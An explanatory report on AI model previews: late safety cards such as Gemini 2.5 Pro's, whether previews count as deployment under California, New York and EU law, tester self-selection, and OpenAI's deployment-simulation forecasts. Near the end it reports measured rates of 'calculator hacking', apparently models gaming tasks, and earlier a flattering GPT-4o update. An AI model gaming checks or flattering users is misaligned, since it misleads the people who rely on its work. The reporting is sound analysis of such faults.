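Google's account leaves unclear whether it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released the model on 25 March. If it had all the results, it could easily have published a short provisional card that day; if it didn't, the public was using a model whose most important tests were unfinished. Google's April statement to Fortune listed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" as the tests that came before release, but didn't mention the dangerous-capability tests. In the card, Google DeepMind wrote that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This is what one would expect if Google had tested 2.5 for these dangers only after releasing it, but it doesn't prove that.

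A provisional card, updated with each new version, would address most of the concerns on both sides. Google's card of 9 May is a good example. It shows the March and May results side by side and marks the tests that Google did not repeat.

### What Google has done since

Google published the card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, much earlier in the process. A copy was online on 18 November 2025, the day the model became available as a public preview. The page had gone offline by the time Kellogg (2025) posted a transcript of the card's benchmark scores in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*. Google also published a separate report on severe risks for the model, dated November 2025. It gave safety testers access to Deep Think, the model's enhanced reasoning mode, before subscribers, as it announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

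Doshi's rule could also have left Gemini 3 Pro without a model card. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists only a preview version, which Google discontinued on 26 March 2026. If Google had waited for general availability, it would never have had to publish a card for the model, even though it was Google's most advanced for part of the preview period.

Cards for later models have followed regularly, including the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) in December, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) in July. Each card gives only its month of publication, which doesn't show whether it came out on the day of release. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview in July 2026, at least four months after its card. OpenAI likewise published a system card for its GPT-5.6 preview.

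Google has published full reports on severe risks less regularly. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, in a version from April 2026 or later, lists one for Gemini 3 Pro and none for any later model. Google also summarises such results in its model cards. People outside the company have little power to hold it to the new practice. In April 2026 Google added a governance section to the framework behind these tests, but the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the section thin and the framework still dependent on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

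### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

Other companies also released AI systems without safety reports in 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, in February and published its system card 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August.

In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish any report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The claim about performance was true. In the table in Google DeepMind's May card, GPT-4.1 trails o3 on all six tests that have scores for both. The argument also fits the wording of the voluntary commitments. The White House commitments cover only models beyond the existing frontier, and the Seoul commitments apply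 to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

As with Google's "experimental" label, users had a model without a safety report, though Google's report was late and OpenAI's was never due. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and that its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to prevent a release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the newer model's risks were serious enough to prevent one. What a model can help people do does not depend on whether its developer sells a better one, and each time a company releases a more capable frontier model, the "not a frontier model" exemption covers more capable models.

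## When the law counts a preview as a release

Google's promises about safety reports were voluntary, and they were open to dispute because nobody had defined "deploying" or set a deadline. California now requires by law a safety report for the largest models, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has its own binding rules. A developer's duties begin when it "deploys" a model under the American laws, or "places it on the market" under the European rules. None of the definitions mentions previews, betas or general availability, so whether a particular preview triggers these duties depends on who gets the model and for what purpose.

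### Deployment in California

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Because this threshold is a fixed number, a developer can't avoid a report on one model by pointing out that it sells a better one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. But a model below the threshold needs no report, however many people use it.

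AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The one exception is giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition does not mention price or set a minimum number of users.

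A developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the time of deployment. Every report must include basic facts, including the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

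If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, Google would have had to publish its model card on 25 March instead of 16 April, unless the release came under the exception. The card could have been short, because summarising the results of catastrophic risk assessments is much less work than writing a full technical report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a particular kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision. Users may therefore learn nothing from the summary about everyday faults such as flattery or invented facts.

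Under these rules, general availability may have no legal significance. The finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was the same model as its last preview. If that preview had counted as deployment, Google would have deployed nothing new at the launch and owed no further report. A developer that changes a model during a preview owes a new report only if the changes are substantial. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether changes are substantial, so much of the decision is theirs.

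A preview that qualifies for the exception also falls outside two of SB 53's other duties. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Their frameworks must also cover how they review safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. A test with outside evaluators is not deployment, and on an ordinary reading it isn't internal use either. The developer would still have to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it.

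### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to revise it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so as of December 2026 no developer owes a report under it.

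The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, defines "deploy" as California does, with the same exception and the same duty to publish a report before or at deployment. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, giving developers 72 hours.

The exception is less important in New York because a large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A large developer that runs a frontier model there for a few testers therefore has to file one, whether or not the test counts as deployment. The statement covers ownership and contact details but doesn't include safety results.

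### Placing a model on the EU market

Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. This means supplying the model for others to use or distribute there as part of its business, even for free. A free preview from a company that hopes to sell the model later would normally count as placing it on the market. A preview that excludes users in the EU would not, so a developer can postpone its European duties this way.

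Two exclusions in the Act apply only until the developer places a model on the market, so neither can settle whether opening a particular preview counts as placing it there. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before the same point, though not testing in real-world conditions.

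The Act has a procedure for testing AI systems on real people before release, but it is for high-risk uses. For example, a company with a tool for sorting job applicants can test it for a limited time without placing it on the market, if it follows a testing plan and meets conditions such as informed consent. A preview of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit this procedure.

The closest thing to official advice is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it for the first time through an API, as a download, or inside a chatbot or an app, which is how developers run most previews. The Commission also treats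 further work on a model by the same company as part of that model's life. On that view, a developer that updates a preview several times placed one model on the market, when it first offered the preview, and has to keep its documentation up to date afterwards.

Whether a small test counts as a release is more open to argument. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by handing over pre-production units for testing. A developer could reasonably say the same about a prototype it lends to a few partners, but less easily about a model that thousands of people use every day.

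### What a developer owes in Europe, and when

Even when a preview counts as placing a model on the market, the AI Act doesn't require the developer to publish a system card. The developer must publish a summary of the model's training content, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and, if the model poses "systemic risk", assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

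The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, contains more detailed promises. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that follows the safety chapter gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a Model Report by the time it places a model with systemic risk on the market. The company explains in the report how it assessed the risks and why it decided to go ahead. It may take up to 15 more working days to submit the full report if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

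Google took almost exactly this long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared 16 working days after the release. The comparison is limited because a Model Report is for regulators, and a company has to publish a summary of it only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Code without giving the people testing its preview anything to read.

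These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gives some developers a reason to argue that a preview was a release. If a model opened as a preview in July 2025 and became generally available that September, counting the preview as the release would give its developer about two more years to comply.

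*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It kept the definitions of "placing on the market", "making available" and "general-purpose model", and the exclusion for testing before a model is placed on the market. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The regulation also allowed real-world testing of more kinds of high-risk product, which does not affect chatbot previews.

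Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned placing on its market any AI system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Opening a public preview in the EU would probably count as placing the system on the market, so the developer of an image generator needs those safeguards before the preview opens.

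### Unfinished software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, deals with unfinished products much more directly. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027. A manufacturer may let people use an unfinished version, such as an alpha or a beta, that does not yet meet the requirements, but only for testing and only for as long as the testing requires. The manufacturer must show users a notice that the software doesn't comply. It should also assess the risks first, and should not force users to upgrade to a version that exists only for testing.

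Most AI previews are outside this act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that a standalone cloud service is not a "product with digital elements", and a model that customers reach through an API is usually such a service. The act does cover downloadable apps, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the app can't work without. The exemption could therefore matter for a product like Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

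Under this clause, the manufacturer must warn people that a version is unfinished and must also treat it as unfinished. Google's previews in the Gemini API would probably fail such a test, since Google allows customers to use them in production. The AI Act and the American laws contain no similar clause for general-purpose models, so developers and regulators have to argue about what words like "use" and "evaluating" mean.

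### Four previews under these definitions

The table assumes that the model is above the relevant threshold and that people in the place concerned can use it.

| Preview | Deployed, under the definition in California and New York? | Placed on the market, under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Free public experimental model | Arguable, but probably yes. The developer may mainly want feedback, while most users want a free chatbot | Clear: yes. A company is supplying the model for use, and free supply counts |
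| Paid preview endpoint | Clear: yes, if customers may use it in production. Arguable if the terms allow only evaluation | Clear: yes. Customers are paying to use the model |
| Opt-in alpha of 5,000 users | Arguable. They joined to give feedback, but may rely on the model for their own work | Arguable, but probably yes. There is no minimum number of users, though the developer could call the alpha testing before market placement |
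| Limited preview for 20 partners | Arguable. Looking for faults fits the exception, and running a business on the model does not | Arguable. Supplying a single business can be enough, but lending out a prototype for testing may not be |

In California and New York, whether a preview counts as a release depends on the developer's primary purpose, and the other facts are mostly evidence of that purpose. Purpose matters less in the EU, where the main issue is whether a company is supplying the model for use in the course of its business.

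The European definition applies whether or not users pay. In California, charging for a preview suggests that the developer is selling a product, although it might charge testers just to cover its computing costs. Offering the preview for free is weak evidence that the developer isn't selling a product, because companies also give products away to win customers. But if the developer trains the model on what free users type, it can reasonably say that it opened the preview to develop the model.

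Production use is better evidence of a release, because a business that puts a preview model into its own product is using the model, even if it also reports faults to the developer. When Google allows this in its terms, or announces that Snap is already doing it, the access is hard to describe as primarily for evaluation. Microsoft would have a better claim to the exception for its early previews on Azure, which customers may normally test only internally.

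But "evaluation" in a software contract often means that a customer is deciding whether to buy. This is evaluation in the everyday sense, and SB 53 does not require that the results go back to the developer. A court could accept that meaning, or could decide that legislators meant testing a model's abilities and risks. Restrictive terms also offer little protection if the developer knows that its customers ignore them.

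Neither the American laws nor the AI Act sets a number of users at which a test becomes a release, so a preview's openness matters less than one might expect. A large audience makes it harder to believe that the developer is testing the model, but even twenty partners have gone beyond evaluating it if they use it to serve their own customers.

The label carries little weight because the developer chooses it and can change what it means. Google, for instance, began allowing production use of its Gemini previews but still called them previews. If a legal duty depended on the label, each company would set its own deadline for publishing safety results. A label such as "experimental" can still support a developer's case if the developer limits how long the test lasts and what people may do with the model.

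### Whether a mass preview can count as evaluation

A developer that opened a free preview to everyone, called it an evaluation, and published no report could argue that it had complied with California's SB 53. The law doesn't limit the number of evaluators, and its exception also covers access for "developing" a model. Developers may still be changing a model during a preview, as Google did when it revised Gemini 2.5 Pro twice before general availability.

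The weak point in this argument is the word "primary". Developers learn from every release, including the finished ones. If learning from users were enough to exempt a release, hardly any release would count as deployment and the duty to report would rarely apply, a result courts usually try to avoid. California's legislators also wrote that the public needs "timely and accurate information" about these models. They required the report to include the model's "release date", which suggests they saw deployment and release as the same event.

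It is less clear whose purpose counts. The most natural reading is that the developer's purpose in giving access counts, but the third party's reason for wanting the model is good evidence of that purpose. A rough test is whether the developer would still have offered the model if it could not collect feedback. Google probably would still have offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it promoted it as its best model and put it in a consumer app, where very few users had come to evaluate a model. The exception would therefore probably not have covered that release.

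There is a good case that an anonymous test on Arena is primarily for evaluation. Anyone can take part, but a developer would have little reason to enter an unreleased model under a code name if it received no votes or conversations in return. A test can therefore be open to the public and still be primarily for evaluation. This favours California's definition over PauseAI UK's proposed one, which counts any publicly accessible model as deployed.

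Unannounced A/B tests are harder to classify. The developer runs one to compare two models, which sounds like evaluation, but the users are doing their ordinary work. If OpenAI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Codex customers in November 2026, as the customers' usage records suggested, those customers may have been using an unreleased model in production without knowing it. If a court counted that as deployment, publishing a system card on launch day would be too late.

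No public complaint, enforcement action or official guidance appears to address whether the exception can cover a mass preview. This may be partly because Google and OpenAI now publish cards for their major previews, so critics have less to complain about. The companies may do this because they think the law requires it, or only to avoid the bad publicity of a late card.

California may not clarify the point soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But SB 53 lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for these updates, not "deploy". A lawsuit by the state could settle what "deploy" means, though the penalties at stake would be modest. California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison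 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York will have the same cap for a first violation and a $3 million cap for later ones.

New York is the more likely source of guidance, because its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. Until the department issues rules, a developer that wants to rely on the exception could copy the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions for unfinished software. It would write down what it is evaluating before the preview opens, tell the testers, forbid production use and set a date for the test to end.

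## Who volunteers, and how they differ from ordinary users

In most previews, the testers choose themselves. They hear about the preview, join it, keep using the model and report what they find. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to take each of these steps, so the people who send reports may have little in common with the model's eventual users.

### From hearing about a preview to reporting a fault

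News of a preview mostly reaches people who follow such news. In an email about test versions of the Firefox browser, a contributor at Mozilla, which makes the browser, argued that Mozilla could control how many people tested a version through the right press and social media messages, but it had not yet shown that it could control what kind of people they were.

People who test an unfinished product may lose work, and the terms may let the developer keep what they type. Those who accept this are probably curious, confident with computers, or in need of something the current product can't do. When Mozilla asked users of pre-release versions of Firefox to send it anonymous performance data, fewer than 3% agreed, according to its *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011).

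Some testers stop using a test version, and those with the worst experience may stop first. Microsoft had this problem when it measured how often test versions of Windows failed, because it counted only machines with 15 days of use. As Xue, Li and colleagues point out in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, a tester who gave up after one day because the display driver didn't work would not appear in the figures.

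Most volunteers who stay never report anything. Mozilla sent a short survey to everyone testing Firefox 4, and about 7% answered it, according to its *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010).

Moderate differences at each step multiply into a large overall difference. This table uses invented numbers for a product with a million users, a tenth of them enthusiasts. Each percentage is the share of people from the previous step who go on to this one.

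| Step | Enthusiasts | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Hear about the preview | 50,000 (50%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| Join it | 10,000 (20%) | 4,500 (5%) |
| Keep using the model | 5,000 (50%) | 900 (20%) |
| Report something | 1,000 (20%) | 90 (10%) |

Enthusiasts are at most five times as likely as other users to get through any single step, but over all four steps they are 100 times as likely to send a report. They make up 10% of users and 92% of the people reporting.

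Whether this distorts a measurement depends on what the developer is measuring. Let p be a person's chance of ending up among those who report, p̄ the average of that chance over all users, and y the quantity of interest, such as the number of faults a person meets in a week. The average among reporters then differs from the average among all users by about

Cov(p, y) / p̄

The covariance Cov(p, y) is zero if people who are likely to report encounter faults as often as everyone else. Suppose the enthusiasts in the table encounter one fault a week and other users encounter three. The true average is 2.8 faults a week, but the average among the people who report is about 1.2. The number of testers does not appear in the formula, so a preview ten times as large, recruited in the same way, would be wrong by the same amount.

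Nearly every copy of Firefox sent Mozilla its start-up time, whether or not the user had agreed to share other performance data, so in November 2011 Mozilla could compare the volunteers with almost everyone. The volunteers' copies started about 2% faster, well within the margin of error, so willingness to share data apparently had little to do with start-up speed. But start-up time was only one of a couple of hundred measures, and Mozilla could check it only because it had the figure for nearly all users.

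### Volunteers for ordinary software

AI companies have published little about how their preview testers differ from other users, so the best measurements come from older kinds of software. Among the 30,000 Firefox 4 beta testers who answered a survey, 96% were male, more than 75% were under 35, and 71% rated themselves technically advanced. Mozilla called its testers "far from representative of the general Firefox population". The survey may exaggerate the gap, because respondents had volunteered for the survey as well as the beta.

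Testers' computers can also differ from those of ordinary users. When Mozilla planned a trial of a new graphics system for Firefox 66, about 2.5% of beta users had qualifying machines, compared with 5% of people on the finished version, according to Mozilla's *Size WebRender experiment for release 66*.

Beta testers for the security company ESET had much more typical computers. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* describes records the company collected in 2015 and 2016 from 87,896 beta testers and 536,275 regular users. Of the testers, 35.3% had 32-bit systems, compared with 34.5% of regular users. Only 52 regular users had a combination of hardware and operating system that no tester shared.

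ESET's testers were about three years younger than its regular users on average, and more often male and IT technicians. The two groups cared about privacy almost equally, which is some evidence that betas don't drive away privacy-conscious people. But these personal details come from a voluntary questionnaire in English that fewer than 8% of either group answered. The groups differed most in where they lived. A larger share of testers than of regular users lived in South America and Europe, and a smaller share in Asia, Africa and Oceania. The beta could therefore have missed faults in translation or local conventions, even though the testers' machines were similar to those of regular users.

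Xue and colleagues found that many people who tested Windows Vista before its release hardly used it. They compared machines running the second beta in June 2006 with machines running the finished product in February 2007, over the first 15 days after installation. Only 6% of the beta machines ran ten or more applications that did not come with Windows, compared with 44% of machines running the finished product. About 30% of the beta machines ran for less than a day in total, compared with 8% after release. Many testers presumably did their real work on another computer. A smaller group of beta machines ran almost constantly with few applications, probably because their owners had left them idle or were running automated tests.

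This light use made the early beta look more reliable than it was. Microsoft made thousands of reliability improvements to Vista during testing, but the measured rate of crashes and freezes rose from the second beta to the release candidate (a nearly finished version) and again in the final product.

Testers of the release candidate for Vista's first big update, Service Pack 1, used it much as customers later used the finished update, and its measured rate of application crashes was within 3.1% of the final rate. An upgrade to a familiar product may attract more typical testers than a new product does. If the same is true of AI, volunteers would be a better guide to a new version of an existing chatbot than to the first version of a browsing agent.

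Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, used data from millions of users to examine 18 characteristics of Windows use. The five that mattered most for reliability all differed between beta testers and later customers: how many applications a machine ran, whether its manufacturer had installed Windows, whether Windows was the 64-bit version, and whether the user belonged to either of two language or regional groups. A developer that compared only the age and technical skill of its testers and customers would have missed these differences.

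### The first users of ChatGPT

ChatGPT allows a rough comparison between early and ordinary users, because it opened as a research preview and reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations. About 80% of the earliest users had typically masculine names, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names were clearly masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

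The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also grew, from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5%, and programming alone made up 4.2%. If the earliest users were even more technical, as seems likely, a developer that tuned ChatGPT to their complaints would have put too much effort into code and too little into recipes, homework and health.

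More than two-thirds of the growth in personal use came from existing users changing what they did as they found new things to ask, rather than from newcomers. Even a perfectly representative group of testers in 2024 would therefore have been a poor guide to use in 2025. The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out business accounts, where some of the programming may have gone.

### AI answers in Google Search

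Google tested AI answers on volunteers for a year before adding them to its search engine for everyone. It first offered them in May 2023 through Search Labs, an opt-in programme, and began broader testing in March 2024, according to Tech Edition's *Google unveils AI overviews in the US*. On 14 May 2024, Google announced the US launch of the answers as AI Overviews. KQED's *Google Unleashes Retooled Search Engine Featuring AI-Generated Responses* (2024) reported that hundreds of millions of people would soon see them. Within days, people were sharing bad answers, including a suggestion to put glue on pizza.

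In *AI Overviews*, a post from the end of that month, Google said it had tested the feature extensively with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and trials on a share of real search traffic. But it added that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" and making searches that Google had not seen before.

One possible explanation for the errors is that the volunteers differed from ordinary users. Someone who switches on an experimental feature expects mistakes, and may try it on the long, complicated questions it was built for. The product was also somewhat different, as 9to5Google (2024) noticed in the week of the launch that AI answers seemed to appear on fewer searches than they had in Search Labs. Differences between users can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google had also run trials on ordinary search traffic. Google's post doesn't compare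 error rates among volunteers and the public, which would help settle the question.

The number of searches probably mattered more. An error that occurs once in ten million answers is unlikely to turn up in a test of one million, but it will occur about 100 times in a billion. Even representative volunteers would have missed many such errors. Google said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays extracts from web pages, but it gave no figure for either. Its claim is consistent with this explanation, because even a tolerable error rate can produce many errors at that scale.

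Some people were also trying to make the feature fail. Once the first screenshots had spread, people had a reason to look for absurd answers they could post. Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and improved its detection of nonsensical searches, so it evidently thought such searches were part of the problem. This explanation is convenient for Google, which did not say how many of the bad answers came from sincere searches.

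The number of searches and the hunt for failures seem enough to explain most of what happened, so the case is weaker evidence against volunteers than it first appears. Google might have done better with more searches and more mischievous red-teamers than with a more typical group in Search Labs.

### What volunteers do well

Self-selection among testers distorts estimates of how common a fault is more than it hinders finding the fault. A developer needs testers who resemble its users to estimate how often a fault occurs, but one tester who encounters the fault and can describe it is enough to show that it exists.

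Heavy users are good at testing new models because they give them long and difficult tasks and know the previous version well enough to notice a change. A programmer can often say which instruction the model ignored and whether the problem happens every time, while another user might only click a thumbs-down. Random selection doesn't guarantee useful comments. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the GPT-4o update that some of the company's expert testers found slightly off.

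Volunteers can still find faults only in the tasks they try. A thousand programmers may never trigger a fault that appears when someone asks for help after a bereavement. Judging by the Windows figures, volunteers may not be heavy users either. A developer can check its own records to see how much they use the model before taking a lack of complaints as a sign that it works well.

### Recruiting by quota

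The most direct remedy is to recruit the people who are missing. After its survey, Mozilla planned to look for more women, older people and less technical users. A developer can set a quota for each group and close the preview to groups that are already full. Given ESET's figures, a quota for each country may also help.

Quotas match testers to the population only on the characteristics the developer chooses. A 70-year-old who volunteers to test a browser is probably not a typical 70-year-old. Quotas can also conflict with other aims of a preview. Xue and colleagues considered recruiting only people who would use a Windows beta as they would the finished product, but judged this impractical. Microsoft could not control who obtained a copy, and it also wanted hardware and software companies to test their own products on the beta, which is not typical use.

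### Reweighting the results

A developer can instead accept whoever comes and correct the figures afterwards. Reweighting means counting results from under-represented groups more heavily and results from over-represented groups less. Suppose that a preview produces 1,000 conversations, and that the developer knows from its existing product how people normally use it:

| | Work | Personal |
|---|---|---|
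| Conversations in the preview | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share among all users | 30% | 70% |
| Conversations with a fault | 16 (2%) | 20 (10%) |

The preview contains 36 faults in 1,000 conversations, a rate of 3.6%. Weighting each group by its share among all users gives

0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.6%

The corrected rate is more than twice the raw one, but it is less certain because most of it comes from only 200 personal conversations. After weighting, the 1,000 conversations give an estimate roughly as precise as one from 390 conversations chosen at random.

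The larger risk is that the volunteers in a group differ from the rest of that group. If ordinary users encounter the fault in 15% of their personal conversations instead of 10%, the true overall rate is 11.1%, and no one could detect the error from the preview data. Weighting also cannot correct for a group with no testers.

Microsoft used a version of this method on Windows. Xue and colleagues sorted machines into ten groups by how many applications they ran and how long they were on, then counted some beta machines more than once so that each group's share matched its share among ordinary customers. For the last Vista test version they examined, this cut the error in the predicted rate of application crashes from 48.5% to 21.9%, and the error for freezes from 50.6% to 12.6%. It also removed the false impression that Vista had become less reliable during testing. Some of the remaining difference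 between the predicted and actual rates may be real, because Microsoft fixed more faults before the release.

The correction worked because a few beta testers used Vista the way customers later would. It failed for Microsoft's own staff because their computers were too standardised; the whole Windows organisation, for example, used the same antivirus program. Li and colleagues later adjusted for differences in the characteristics they had studied, and improved the accuracy of Microsoft's predictions by about 59%.

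An AI developer could group conversations by topic, length and language in the same way. But it would have to know how people use the finished product, and it can't know that for the first version of a new product.

### Inviting people at random

A developer can address the first step of self-selection, hearing about the preview, by inviting people at random from its list of users. They then don't have to follow technology news to learn about it. They can still refuse, so those who take part are still volunteers.

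The share of people who accept therefore matters a great deal. Suppose 10% accept and 2% of them meet a certain fault. The rate for everyone invited could then be anywhere from 0.2%, if nobody who refused would have met the fault, to 90.2%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the data alone can't exclude them. If 80% accept, the range shrinks to between 1.6% and 21.6%. Payment and reminders can raise the share who accept, though payment attracts some people who want only the money.

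Random invitation has an advantage over an open call even when few people accept. The developer knows whom it invited, so it can compare the past behaviour of those who accepted and those who refused, and reweight the results to account for any difference.

Developers can instead test on ordinary users without inviting them, as in an A/B test. This avoids self-selection but raises the problem of consent again. A Mozilla contributor who had run trials of modified versions of Firefox for three years always used the main release channel, partly because its users "act quite a bit different than pre-release".

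### Replaying ordinary users' conversations

Deployment simulation, the replaying of past conversations with a new model, avoids the need for testers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that could identify the users.
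2. Delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody has seen before.
4. Use a second AI model, with fixed instructions, to count each known kind of fault.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which use deliberately difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the rate of a fault later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

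The method was less impressive when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than that assumption for only 11 of 20 kinds of fault, and its average score was no better. It also forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

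Most of the largest errors came from imperfectly reproducing the conditions in which ChatGPT runs, such as its tools. When the researchers removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. People's requests therefore seem to change fairly little from one GPT-5 model to the next, though a much more capable model could change them.

OpenAI later reported a smaller median error, a factor of 1.2, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but for an easier task. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 12 or 8. OpenAI got this figure by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with what had really happened. This tests how well the simulation copies ChatGPT, but not how accurate the forecast for GPT-5.6 was, because the model and its users' requests were the same as before.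 OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since then.

Many people are still missing from the simulation. OpenAI uses conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. In the main study it also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, employees, and use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API. For the GPT-5.6 forecast it excluded conversations with media such as images. People may choose a Temporary Chat, or refuse to share data, because they want to discuss something sensitive. If so, the simulation misses some of the conversations in which a bad answer would do the most harm. This is self-selection again, since users choose their own privacy settings, and reweighting can't fully correct it because OpenAI doesn't analyse the missing conversations.

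The same study includes a rare test of how well volunteers' conversations predict faults among ordinary users. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations from ChatGPT's own users. Using WildChat, the researchers also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the WildChat conversations were also about two years older.

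## How many testers a preview needs, and for how long

Even a representative group of testers can miss a fault if the group is too small or the preview ends too soon. A developer needs far fewer testers to see a fault once than to measure whether it has become more common.

### Seeing a fault at least once

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share p of a model's replies, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that n replies contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one case, that has to equal 5%:

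(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works for rare faults because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

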